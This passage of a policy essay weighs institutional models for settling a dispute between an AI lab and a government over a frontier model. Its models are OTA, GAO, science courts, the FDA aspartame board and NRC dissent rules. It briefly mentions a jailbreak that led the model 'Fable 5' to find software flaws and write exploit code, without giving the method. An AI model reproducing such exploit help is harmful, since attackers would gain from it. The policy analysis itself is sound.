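OTA's design protected it better from partisan capture than from abolition. Once the board had given up control of hiring, neither party could easily influence the office's findings, but a majority that disliked them could cut off its funding. Congress stopped funding OTA without repealing the 1972 act, and the office has existed only on paper since. An AI panel that relied on annual appropriations would be just as vulnerable. Multi-year funding, or a fee on every lab that releases a frontier model, would make the panel harder to close after one unpopular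 decision.

### GAO's technology team

Congress gradually turned to GAO for some of the same work. It set aside up to $500,000 for a pilot study and asked for results by 15 June 2002. GAO consulted 35 outside experts and that November published its report on the use of biometrics at the border. It produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, or about one a year.

In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team had 49 analysts, and GAO planned to expand it to 140. It publishes full assessments as well as two-page background explainers called Science & Tech Spotlights. A member of Congress could use a Spotlight to learn what a jailbreak is before a hearing, but not to determine whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers Mythos-level help.

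GAO has some advantages as a place to make technical judgments. Its head serves a 15-year term that the president alone cannot cut short. GAO also asks the agency it is examining for comments and prints them with the final report. After the Carter dispute, Warner wanted OTA to adopt this practice, and he was right, because readers in 1984 could have seen the Pentagon's objections next to Carter's argument from the first day. An AI panel could likewise publish comments from both the lab and the government, perhaps giving each 48 hours to reply.

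In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the scientific advice available to Congress. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and adding a small office for a science and technology adviser to Congress. Because Congress had been building up GAO's team since 2002, the Academy did not evaluate reviving OTA, so its review is not evidence against doing so.

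Draft bills published in July 2026 cover both ideas. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's technology team permanent by law, and its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the adviser's office.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

To revive OTA, Congress would only need to fund it and appoint a new board. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025. That is about a sixth of OTA's peak funding, or less after adjusting for inflation since 2019.

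On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. The bill specifies no funding, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

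The two-week deadline responds to the old complaint about slowness. If the office had existed in June, its answer to a question asked on the night of the Fable 5 shutdown would have been due on 26 June, four days before the government lifted its controls. That answer might have been useful if the office had been able to see Amazon's report and get someone to run tests. Without the report and the tests, two weeks is only long enough to summarise what other people have said.

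Will also reports that the staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. For an AI dispute body, this would be a cheap way to recruit people who know the newest models. The arrangement is less suitable for judging disputes, because an engineer who expects to return to a lab in a few months has an interest in how that lab fares.

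In their announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), the sponsors propose a revived OTA as a source of independent advice for members writing laws, not as a judge of disputes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn describes a draft bill that AI lobbyists have been offering to Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. A revived OTA could advise Congress on whether to set the threshold there. If the bill passed, someone else would have to decide, probably within days, whether a particular model met it.

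## Has a science court ever worked?

A science court is a panel of scientists that hears experts argue both sides of a factual question, rules on what the evidence supports, and leaves the policy to someone else. Nobody has run one in the full form its inventors wanted. The closest official attempt was a board of three scientists that the FDA convened to judge the sweetener aspartame. They ruled unanimously in 1980, and the head of the agency overruled them about nine months later. Smaller trials at universities went more smoothly, but no decision depended on them.

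### The procedure on paper

According to *Science Courts* (Field), the physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a science court to a House subcommittee on 16 March 1967, then published the idea in the journal Science. He worried about what he called mixed decisions, in which a government must make a moral or political choice before scientists have agreed on the facts. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) explains that Kantrowitz distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He wanted to separate the scientific question from the political one and the people judging from the people arguing, and to publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of distinguished judges to the proposal.

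Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, had reached much the same idea on his own in 1973, after studying disputes over nuclear power and fluoridation. He recalls in Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, that the experts in these disputes tended to talk past each other. The Ford administration set up a task force on the idea, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member. The procedure it proposed in 1976 went roughly like this:

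1. The organisers choose a policy dispute in which experts disagree about the facts.
2. Interested groups apply to argue each side, and the court selects among them much as an agency selects a contractor. The people who run the two cases are called case managers.
3. The organisers appoint judges who are established scientists in neighbouring fields, so that they can follow the argument without having taken part in it.
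4. Each case manager submits a list of factual statements, and the judges check that no policy preferences have slipped in.
5. Each side says which of the other's statements it accepts. Those become agreed facts.
6. The two sides argue about the remaining statements in public and cross-examine each other.
7. The court publishes the agreed facts, its findings on the contested ones, and a list of points on which nobody knows enough to say.

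The court would not recommend any public action, as Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, made clear.

The exchange of statements is the most useful part of this procedure for a dispute about an AI model. In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could probably have agreed within a day that Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to find some software flaws. The only important item on their list of disagreements might have been whether the technique gave attackers help they couldn't get from other public models. Nobody asked the two sides to write such a list.

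### Why the full test never took place

Kantrowitz called his invention the Institution for Scientific Judgment. The journalist Daniel Greenberg renamed it the "science court" in what Mazur calls a snide article, and the name stuck. Mazur thinks the name did the idea lasting harm because it suggested a body that could dictate scientific truth.

Even so, the plan had plenty of support at first. About 250 people came to a meeting on it in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had been its best-known critic, but by the end of the meeting she endorsed a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. The plans faded after Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, because the new administration, though not hostile to the experiment, had other priorities.

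The best-known attempt to use a science court in a real dispute was in Minnesota, but the court never met. Paul Wellstone, who co-wrote a book about the protest, said in a WFMT radio interview that it began after a farmer named Jim Nelson found out by accident in June 1974 that two electricity cooperatives planned to run the country's largest direct-current power line over his land. By December 1977, the protesters' newsletter was calling for a science court and a halt to construction, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*.

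The protesters had good reason to want both a hearing and a halt to construction. A hearing that ended after the cooperatives had finished the line would have done the farmers little good. But a halt would have cost the cooperatives money even if they later won. The same problem would arise with a disputed AI model, since whichever side benefits from the status quo has no reason to hurry.

### Aspartame: three days of hearings in seven years

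The FDA came closer to a science court than Minnesota did. It approved aspartame for dry foods in July 1974. The next month John Olney, a medical researcher who had studied how some amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected and asked for a hearing. They had a legal right to a formal hearing before a judge, but gave it up for a "public board of inquiry" of three outside scientists, a procedure the FDA had never used before.

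The main dates come from the FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) and from GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1974 | Olney and Turner object and request a hearing |
| December 1975 | The FDA suspends its approval because of doubts about the manufacturer's studies |
| December 1978 | Outside pathologists finish auditing 12 of the studies |
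| June 1979 | The FDA announces the board |
| 30 January to 1 February 1980 | The board holds its hearing |
| 1 October 1980 | The board revokes the approval |
| 15 July 1981 | The commissioner releases a summary of his decision to reverse the board |

The aspartame case took almost seven years, but the hearing took only three days. Much of the delay before the hearing came from an audit, which the FDA ordered after its investigators found problems in the laboratory records of G.D. Searle, the company that made aspartame. The auditors concluded that the studies were authentic. The board can't fairly be blamed for that delay, but it did take eight months to write its decision, and the commissioner reversed it more than nine months later.

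The choice of judges went well. Olney, Searle and the FDA's own food bureau each nominated candidates, and the acting commissioner picked one from each list: a brain anatomist, a pathologist and a nutritional biochemist. The judges voted 3 to 0, according to UPI (1987), even though each came from a different list.

According to GAO, the board could revoke the approval itself, and its decision would stand unless the commissioner overturned it. Jasanoff describes the board's judgment as merely advisory, but the FDA could not ignore it the way it could ignore an advisory committee's vote.

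### Where the board and the commissioner disagreed

The board settled one of the two scientific questions it had to answer. Olney and Turner feared that aspartame could damage children's brains and cause mental retardation or hormonal problems. The board found that nobody could plausibly eat enough to cause this harm. An adult would have to swallow about 600 tablets, or 24 litres of sweetened drink, in one sitting to raise one of the sweetener's ingredients to the danger level for a pregnant woman. The commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, adopted the board's reasoning.

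The other question was whether aspartame caused brain tumours in rats. In the more important of Searle's studies, 12 of the 320 rats that ate aspartame developed brain tumours, compared with one in the control group. The board thought this might be a real effect, partly because tumours were somewhat more common at the higher doses. When it pooled the groups in pairs, the rate was 3.1 per cent for the two lower doses and 4.3 per cent for the two higher doses.

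Much depended on how often such rats get brain tumours without treatment. Olney cited 49 tumours in 59,812 untreated rats, or less than 0.1 per cent. The FDA's food scientists replied that published rates ran from 0.09 to 5.8 per cent, and that some of the low figures came from careless searches. In one study, for example, researchers had examined an organ under the microscope only if it already looked abnormal. The board sided with Olney. It considered the 3.5 per cent rate among control rats in another Searle study "bizarre" and gave that study little weight.

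Hayes sided with the food scientists. He relied especially on National Cancer Institute figures showing that 8 of 368 untreated rats (2.2 per cent) of the same strain, from the same supplier, had developed brain tumours. This was very close to the rate among Searle's controls, so he compared the treated rats with the controls in the same study and saw no clear effect. He also argued that the apparent link with dose depended largely on one unusual tumour, in a rat that died at 12 weeks old, and that the board had made factual errors about how early the tumours appeared.

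The evidence was thin enough for competent people to disagree about it. When Olney first went through the files in 1978, he counted 12 tumours among the treated rats and none among 120 controls. If aspartame had no effect, the probability that none of the 12 tumours would be in the controls was about 2 per cent. The later count added one tumour in a control rat, and the probability that the controls would have at most one of the 13 was about 9 per cent. Many scientists would call the first result significant but not the second.

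By law, Searle had to show a "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless, and the FDA did not have to prove harm. Under that rule, the board's request for more animal tests looks defensible. Hayes had a new Japanese study that the board had not seen, which appeared to show no tumour effect in another strain of rat. But he acknowledged that the participants in the hearing had not critiqued it. His reversal would have been more convincing if the board had examined the study first.

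He also went against most of his advisers on the tumour question. GAO reports that three of the five FDA staff members who reviewed it for him did not think Searle had proved its case. UPI identifies the three as statisticians, one of whom called the tumour data "worrisome". GAO found no evidence that anyone had put pressure on Hayes, and the advisers said he had heard their concerns. But GAO did not judge the science, so it could not say who was right.

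The board was still useful because Hayes had to answer it in print, study by study, and anyone can check his reasons against the board's. The Commerce Department published no comparable reasoning when it imposed the controls on Fable 5 or when it lifted them.

According to the FDA's own account, the agency asked the board whether to allow aspartame in foods or withdraw its approval, and what the labels should say if it was allowed. The board was therefore deciding policy as well as facts, which makes it hard to accept Jasanoff's view that it failed to give useful advice because it separated the science too strictly from the FDA's decision. Kantrowitz would have stopped at the question about rats. If the FDA had done the same, Hayes could have accepted "the studies don't rule out an effect" as a finding and then defended his own view of how much doubt was tolerable.

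### A slower board, and rules that still exist

The FDA used the procedure again for Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive made by Upjohn. After the agency refused to approve the drug in 1978, Upjohn asked for a board, which the FDA announced in July 1979. The board did not hear testimony until January 1983. *FDA holds Depo-Provera hearings* (Gollub, 1983) reports that women's groups, family planning centres and the industry all spoke over two days. On 26 October 1984 the board recommended against approval. It called most of the studies that Upjohn had sponsored "uncoordinated" and "haphazard", according to the Multinational Monitor's *The Case Against Depo-Provera* (1985). The recommendation came more than five years after the FDA announced the board, and a long audit like the one in the aspartame case does not explain the delay.

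The rules for these boards were still in force in July 2026. *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the parties 30 days to nominate members and 10 more to comment on each other's nominees. It requires the FDA to announce the first hearing at least 15 days ahead but sets no deadline for the board's decision. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, which is less time than the parties to an FDA board have to nominate members. The parties can save time by agreeing to use one of the agency's standing committees as the board, which suggests that the judges for AI disputes should also be chosen before a dispute arises.

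The rules on evidence are most worth copying. Before the board first meets, the responsible FDA official must file the factual documents from the agency's main files on the subject, "whether favorable or unfavorable" to the official's position. The other parties have the same duty, and a party that doesn't make a good-faith effort to comply loses its right to the hearing. If these rules had applied to the Commerce Department and Anthropic, Anthropic would have known by the first hearing which finding it had to answer. It would also have had to disclose, well before 30 June, that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of the flaws.

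### The trials at universities

Mazur ran a small trial himself in New York State, in a dispute over whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage lines were dangerous. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same official hearings, but they had never discussed their disagreement with each other directly. Mazur acted as a go-between:

- Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who thought the lines might be hazardous, gave him a list of their factual claims.
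- Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable.
- Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents generally found the new version much better.

Mazur stopped there because he had wanted to find out whether the factual issues could be isolated, and he thought they clearly could. One side discovered that it had misunderstood the other's position. Some disagreements disappeared once the authors made a statement less extreme or more specific.

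Kantrowitz held hearings at Dartmouth College and the University of California, Berkeley. They covered missile defence and the health effects of chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. Missile defence suited the Dartmouth experiments because it combined a technical question with a political one. The information scientist Eugene Garfield suggested in *Contemplating a Science Court* that a science court might rule on whether a defence system was technically feasible, without ruling on whether the country should want one.

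The hearings were more like college seminars than trials, though the organisers kept policy out of the discussion. Mazur says they worked well and most of the audience seemed to find them educational. This was a modest test, because nobody at Dartmouth could cancel the missile programme and nobody would lose a product or a job over the result.

### Can anyone keep facts and values apart?

Critics had doubted this from the start. The physicist Barry Casper argued in 1976 that choosing which questions matter involves political values, so a court that picked its questions could not be neutral. He also thought that separating the facts from policy was undesirable, because policy considerations made them important.

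Mazur calls the objection a red herring. He says that separating facts from values was not a serious problem in any of the trials, and that people could always discuss whether the Love Canal chemicals had made residents ill without discussing who should pay. He accepts that values affect all science to some degree. He only wanted to remove obvious bias, where people who favour a policy keep finding facts that suit it.

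The aspartame case suggests that Mazur is right about writing the question but too optimistic about answering it. The question "Does aspartame cause brain tumours in rats?" contains no policy, but the judges still had to choose between two background rates and decide how much doubt was acceptable, and those choices determined the result. A panel on AI would face similar choices. It could directly test whether a prompt gets a model to write a working exploit in at least half of 100 attempts, but it couldn't decide whether the prompt provides dangerous uplift until somebody had said which other models and tools to compare it with. It would be better for the two sides to argue about that comparison before the tests, when neither knows which choice will help it.

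### Adversaries and judges

Another complaint was that adversaries try to win rather than find the truth. The law professor Abraham Sofaer called the adversary method "peculiarly ill-suited" to scientific questions, because it aims at a fair process more than a correct answer. Mazur's power-line trial gives some evidence against this. Becker and Marino made their claims more precise because an opponent would attack them. But they exchanged written lists through a referee, which is very different from cross-examination.

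The FDA boards avoided cross-examination too. Their rules call for "a scientific inquiry rather than a legal trial". Participants may not interrupt each other, and the board's members ask most of the questions. So the trials support letting opponents criticise each other's claims, but they provide very little evidence about the courtroom methods that Kantrowitz added in 1975.

Jasanoff would drop the contest. Her best example concerns sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes fatal allergic reactions. The FDA had an outside panel of experts review the evidence. In its draft, the panel concluded that warning labels would be enough. After holding a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists, it changed its mind and recommended banning sulfites on some foods, such as fresh produce at salad bars. The FDA followed the advice and met no serious opposition.

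This is a good argument for showing people a draft. The aspartame board did not publish one, and the parties could only file objections after it had ruled. If the board made factual errors about the tumours, Searle might have caught them in time. But sulfites were probably an easier case, because people had died and a partial ban still let the industry keep most of its uses of them. Jasanoff's other success was a review of the ozone standard in which the EPA consulted its scientists repeatedly, but the EPA had also improved its methods since the earlier dispute, which may also explain the success. Neither example shows that discussion would work when a government has already switched off a company's main product.

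Critics also doubted that anyone could find suitable judges. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin thought that no judge would be free of predispositions. Richard Talbott pointed out that anybody who understood a dispute well enough to judge it would already have a view. Taking judges from neighbouring fields is meant to solve this, but it can leave a board without the expertise it needs. None of the three scientists on the aspartame board was a statistician, although the tumour question was largely statistical. Jasanoff notes that people accused the board of bias anyway, because of its members' disciplines and institutions.

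Taking one panel member from each side's list seems better, because it balances the experts' leanings and makes a unanimous finding much harder to dismiss. Officials rejected Katie Moussouris's opinion of Amazon's report partly because Anthropic had chosen her. They would have found it harder to reject the opinion of a panel that included their own nominee.

### Too much authority, or too little?

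Some opponents compared the science court to Orwell's *1984*. They feared that its verdicts would silence dissenting scientists and seem more certain than the evidence allowed. Nothing in the trials supports these fears, and in practice science courts have had too little authority. The aspartame verdict silenced no one, and the commissioner reversed it. The university hearings had no official force.

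A court that ruled on AI models might be different, because a government could quote a favourable verdict for years after the models had changed. The task force's third category, for questions that nobody knows enough to answer, would help prevent this. It would also help if the panel named in its ruling the exact version of the model and safeguards it had tested.

Mazur eventually decided that the court did not need judges. In his experience, the two sides could usually agree on most of the facts, and the available data could never settle the few claims that remained, so judges would only have reported that the answers were unknown. He suggested replacing them with a referee who would help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about. His conclusion is more persuasive because he had helped come up with the idea of using judges.

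Mazur's point doesn't carry over well to AI. Testers can run a disputed prompt on a disputed model hundreds of times in a day, whereas nobody could rerun the leak at Love Canal. They could use a referee's list of disagreements to decide what to test, but someone would still have to interpret the results. Mazur's point holds better for misalignment, which researchers have no settled way to measure.

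He also overlooked that judges can use the burden of proof to decide a case when the answer is unknown. The aspartame board essentially said it didn't know, and because Searle had the burden of proof, aspartame stayed off the market.

### Getting both sides to attend

In every trial Mazur knew of, the side losing the political fight wanted a science court because it had little to lose, and the winning side had to be talked into it because it saw only a risk. He concluded that such disputes are mainly political by the time they reach the public, and that science courts belong in universities.

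The official cases fit this pattern. In Minnesota, the protesters asked for a science court while the cooperatives were trying to build their line. Olney and Turner asked for a hearing after the FDA had approved aspartame, and Upjohn asked for one after the FDA had rejected Depo-Provera. In June 2026, Anthropic would have had good reason to accept a hearing, but the Commerce Department would have had almost no reason to, because it already had the order it wanted.

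The FDA cases also show how to get around the problem. The law entitled Olney and Turner to a hearing, so they did not need to persuade Searle to agree to one. The board replaced that hearing because everyone preferred it to waiting for a judge, and Searle agreed to keep aspartame off the market temporarily. A lab and a government might likewise accept a scientific panel if the alternative were a slower, more formal hearing that neither could refuse.

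Jurs proposes a permanent version, a federal court for the most complex scientific and technical cases, inspired partly by the specialised courts for patents and bankruptcy. Such a court could bind the government, which no FDA board could do. But Congress would have to create it and let labs challenge the facts behind an order, not only the official's legal power to issue it.

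## How do nuclear regulators handle dissent from their own experts?

An agency can write rules for its own dissenting experts without an act of Congress, which a new federal court would require. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such rules since 1980. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can file a non-concurrence, and one who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a differing professional opinion (DPO).

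A dispute between a lab and a government may hide another within the government. According to Anthropic, the testers at CAISSI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, but outsiders don't know whether any of them objected to the June order. A formal objection at the NRC would at least have left a record.

### Objecting to a draft

The NRC (2020) set out the non-concurrence process in Management Directive 10.158. It is mainly for employees with a part in the document, such as its author, a reviewer or someone who has to approve it. Managers can let other employees use it, but contractors can't. It works like this:

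1. The employee first raises the disagreement informally, unless there is a good reason not to.
2. Once the draft is going round for approval, the employee announces the objection and normally has five business days to submit a form giving reasons and alternatives.
3. The employee's supervisor reads the form and can add comments.
4. A senior manager, normally one level above the official who will sign the document, takes charge and names a coordinator. The coordinator and the employee agree on a summary of the issues.
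5. The coordinator writes an evaluation if the employee has asked for one, then sends the draft and the objection back to everyone who has to approve the document.
6. The senior manager approves the response. Except in rare cases, the official can't sign the document before then.

The fifth step gives objections some influence, because colleagues who have approved the draft can change their minds after reading the objection. The agency can still go ahead if the employee remains unconvinced. But if the document goes to the commissioners who run the NRC, the objection goes with it. In one recent paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff disclosed that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen their findings.

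The 2020 directive set no time limit. The schedule depends on the document's deadline, which managers can extend to deal with an objection.

### Challenging a settled position

Management Directive 10.159 and its handbook (NRC, 2023) allow almost any employee or contractor to file a differing professional opinion (DPO). The main exceptions are the commissioners, certain policy appointees, and lawyers representing the agency in the same matter. Filers who want to keep their names from colleagues can ask a manager to file for them.

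The filer has to identify the agency's position, explain what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and propose alternatives. The filer also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. The agency then had these goals for each step:

| Step | Who is responsible | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the submission | Programme manager and director of enforcement | 10 |
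| Try to settle it informally | Programme manager, with the filer and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Appoint a panel | Programme manager, with the filer and senior officials | 10 |
| Review the issue and report | The panel | 75 |
| Decide | Head of the office that took the disputed position, or a deputy | 30 |

These goals add up to 135 business days, or about six months. They were flexible, and officials could act sooner on an urgent safety problem, but filing a DPO did not suspend the position it challenged.

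The panel normally has three members, including one chosen from a list the filer can supply. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office. No member should have authority over the filer, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. Before the review begins, the panel and the filer try to agree on a written summary of the issues, and the panel must then stay within it. The summary is much like the list of contested statements in a science court, and it prevents the dispute from growing during the review.

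The panel only advises. The head of the office whose position the filer disputes normally makes the decision. That official must give written reasons but can reject all of the panel's recommendations.

Employees can appeal within 15 business days, but contractors cannot. The appeal goes to the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior career manager, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. There is no second panel. The goal for the whole appeal was 77 business days. Meanwhile, the employee still has to do any work that follows from the disputed decision.

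The person who filed the dissent can ask for the case file to be made public when the case closes. Management decides what to release and can redact the file. Outsiders can also request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

An older case shows how much the choice of panel can matter. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) examined an earlier version of the system, in which a dissent went through two panels. In one dispute, everyone on the first panel reported to a director who disagreed with the filer, and the panel sided with the director. A second panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the result. The 2023 handbook only partly fixes this, because the chair normally comes from another office but the other members can still work for the person who will decide the case.

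### Diablo Canyon: 14 months

Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2008 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, identified a new fault, the Shoreline fault, very close to the site. The company later estimated that this and two other nearby faults could shake the plant with a peak acceleration of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 times that of gravity.

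One of the earthquakes in the plant's licensing documents had a peak ground acceleration of only 0.4 g. Peck argued that the plant could face stronger shaking than this, so it was operating outside its licence and should not run until the company showed that its safety equipment could withstand that shaking. He objected to an inspection report through the non-concurrence process in early 2012 and filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) in July 2013.

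The NRC relied on a 1970s analysis of how the Diablo Canyon plant would withstand a large earthquake on the Hosgri fault. That analysis used a peak ground acceleration of 0.75 g, and the new estimates were below that. An office director rejected Peck's differing professional opinion in May 2014. Peck appealed, and the executive director rejected the appeal that September, about 14 months after Peck had filed the opinion, and the plant kept running throughout that time.

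The two sides largely agreed on how strong the shaking could be, but they disagreed about which earthquake the licence set as the test and what the company had to prove before it could use the more lenient one. More seismology would not have settled either question. Choosing the baseline for an AI threshold raises the same problem.

The public learned of the DPO in August 2014, when the Associated Press obtained a copy. For more than a year before that, people living near the plant did not know that its former lead inspector thought it was breaking the rules. The NRC released the case file after it decided the appeal. Readers could then see the reasons on both sides, which no one has been able to do with the Fable 5 order.

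### Palo Verde: a dispute about a temporary permission

On 15 December 2016, an emergency diesel generator broke apart during a test at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona. Each reactor there has two such generators to power its safety systems if the grid fails. The licence allowed the affected reactor to run for ten days with one out of service. The NRC extended that limit to 21 days shortly before Christmas, and to 62 days in early January 2017.

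Some Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff filed differing professional opinions against the decision to let a reactor run with only one of its two emergency generators. They thought it was wrong to let the reactor run this way for so long. The agency's guidance had treated 14 days as the usual maximum for an extension of this kind. The permission stood, and the reactor kept running while the company repaired the generator.

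A differing professional opinion (DPO) would have been too slow to stop the reactor from running on the disputed permission. The 62 days ended in mid-February, but under the later 135-day goal, a DPO filed on the day of the second extension would have been due for a decision in July. That decision could still have changed the guidance for future generator failures.

A non-concurrence would have suited the case better, because it normally delays the document. But a slow one would have led to the opposite outcome by default, because the reactor would have had to shut down when its ten days ran out.

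Filing a dissent can be useful despite these two cases. The NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) reviewed all 47 dissents since the previous review in 1994. Its panel of five managers and a union representative judged that 13 of the filers had made contributions that deserved recognition, and that seven of the 13 had not received any. The panel recommended cash awards for two of those seven because their dissents had led to better regulatory decisions. Most of the panel were managers judging their own agency's scheme, but they would hardly have found so many useful objections if the agency had nothing to gain from dissent.

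### Does filing damage a career?

For the 2000 audit, the inspector general's staff interviewed 27 people who had used the system. Sixteen of them said some form of retaliation follows a filing. Of all 59 people interviewed, including managers and panel members, 18 described a total of 30 instances of what they saw as retaliation or discouragement.

At least 11 of the 30 were complaints about how the agency had handled the case, such as a late decision or a panel that ignored part of the issue. Others were much more serious. Four people said that filing had affected their appraisals or careers, and three instances involved investigations or allegations of wrongdoing against the staff who had raised the issue. The auditors recorded what people believed but did not establish that managers had retaliated.

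The 2002 panel heard the same fears, but this is weak independent confirmation because the panel judged the inspector general's survey and interviews sufficient and did not survey the staff again.

The fullest evidence comes from a study by the NRC's Office of Enforcement, which became public with redactions in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). It brought together two decades of staff surveys:

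- In 1998, 45 per cent of employees thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC. By 2015, 77 per cent did.
- In 2002, 37 per cent thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. By 2015, 64 per cent did.
- Neither figure had changed significantly since 2009.
- In 2015, 20 per cent had heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view.
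- About a third thought that using the formal procedures harmed a career, and about half did not know.

Around 15 per cent said they would not use the procedures, and most of those gave fear of the consequences as the reason.

Formal complaints of reprisal were much rarer. The study found only about five from the previous three years and could not determine their outcomes. The low number is weak evidence that reprisals were rare, because someone who fears retaliation for filing a DPO may also fear it for complaining about retaliation. In 2010 the inspector general had confirmed that several people received lower performance ratings right after they filed non-concurrences, but couldn't show that the filings were the cause.

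The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blacked out the survey answers of people who had filed a differing professional opinion (DPO), arguing that so few had answered that readers might identify them. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, obtained the missing page. According to *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018), every DPO filer who answered the 2016 survey reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum acknowledged that only one person might have answered.

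His stronger point was that the NRC counts even the perception of reprisal as a problem at the power plants it regulates. By that standard, the agency had a problem too. There is strong evidence that its staff feared retaliation but only patchy evidence that it happened. Fear alone, however, is enough to weaken a system that depends on people volunteering to speak up.

The study also found that the NRC had no specific policy against reprisal for differing views expressed outside the formal procedures. Congress later required the NRC to report on how it was responding to the study. By 2023 the agency had a policy for handling claims of retaliation over safety concerns. Staff could also complain to the inspector general, file a grievance or go to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency that protects whistleblowers.

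### From 135 days to 21

The NRC often missed its own time limits. In 2000 the inspector general found that DPOs over the previous five years had taken about 200 days on average, excluding one that had already been open for six years and another that had taken five. With both included, the average rose to more than 900 days.

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency revised the program on 6 March 2026. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. For differing professional opinions (DPOs), the target falls from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 11 business days, so a DPO filed on the night of the shutdown and resolved in the shortest target time would have ended on the day the government lifted the controls.

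The NRC plans to save time in three ways. It ranks each issue by its safety significance and spends less effort on the minor ones. It checks whether it has dealt with the same issue before. Staff who work on a dissent now do so full-time until they finish.

The last change, full-time assignment, is the most convincing. The 2002 panel had blamed much of the delay on cases waiting behind other work. A reviewer who spends one day a week on a case could finish it in a fifth of the time by working on it full time, without giving it any less thought. Full-time assignment is also practical because the agency gets only about ten formal dissents a year or fewer.

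The safety ranking is riskier, because how serious a problem is may be exactly what the expert and the agency disagree about. On Peck's reading of the Diablo Canyon licence, the reactor should not have been running, while the NRC's reading made the dispute a paperwork question. Spending less on trivial issues makes sense, and *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors, had recommended it. But the filer should at least be able to challenge the ranking before it limits the review.

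Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had tried the new process twice and beaten the targets "easily". The two cases averaged 7.5 business days, almost 87 per cent less than the old figure for non-concurrences.

Two cases can show that such a fast review is possible, but not that it will be typical, particularly if both issues were simple. Both were non-concurrences, so they provide very little evidence about DPOs, which need a panel. Under the 2023 handbook, the filer could take ten business days just to comment on the summary of issues, which is almost all of the new minimum. An average time also doesn't show whether the reviewers missed anything or whether the filers thought they had a fair hearing. The NRC does not seem to have published results since. Useful results would include how often a dissent changed a decision, how many filers appealed,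 and whether outside experts who reread a few of the files agreed with the outcome.

Even 7.5 business days might have been too slow for Palo Verde, because that would have used up roughly all of the reactor's original ten-day allowance.

### Speed under a less independent NRC

The case for handling dissent faster predates the current administration. Staff complained about delays for decades, and in July 2024 President Biden signed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to keep the effect of dissents on its schedules proportionate to their safety importance. The revision also responds to Trump's Executive Order 14300, which the NRC says requires a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance.

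That means the NRC is changing how it handles objections while changing almost everything its experts might object to. On 25 March 2026, less than three weeks after the new targets came in, the commissioners voted for lighter reactor inspections. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), this and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The agency says the plants' safety records justify the cut. That may be right, but an agency most needs to hear from inspectors who disagree when it is making changes like these.

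Faster handling could help that inspector, because an objection that managers answer in three weeks can still change a draft rule, but after six months the rule will probably be final. However, managers under pressure to meet a deadline may use it as a reason to dismiss hard objections.

White House influence is a bigger worry than the deadlines, because it affects who makes the final decision. The DPO process depends on the office director, the executive director or the commissioners being able to change the agency's position. If major decisions now need White House or Energy Department consent, as the officials who spoke to Camacho said, an expert could persuade everyone in the NRC who handles a DPO and still not change the decision.

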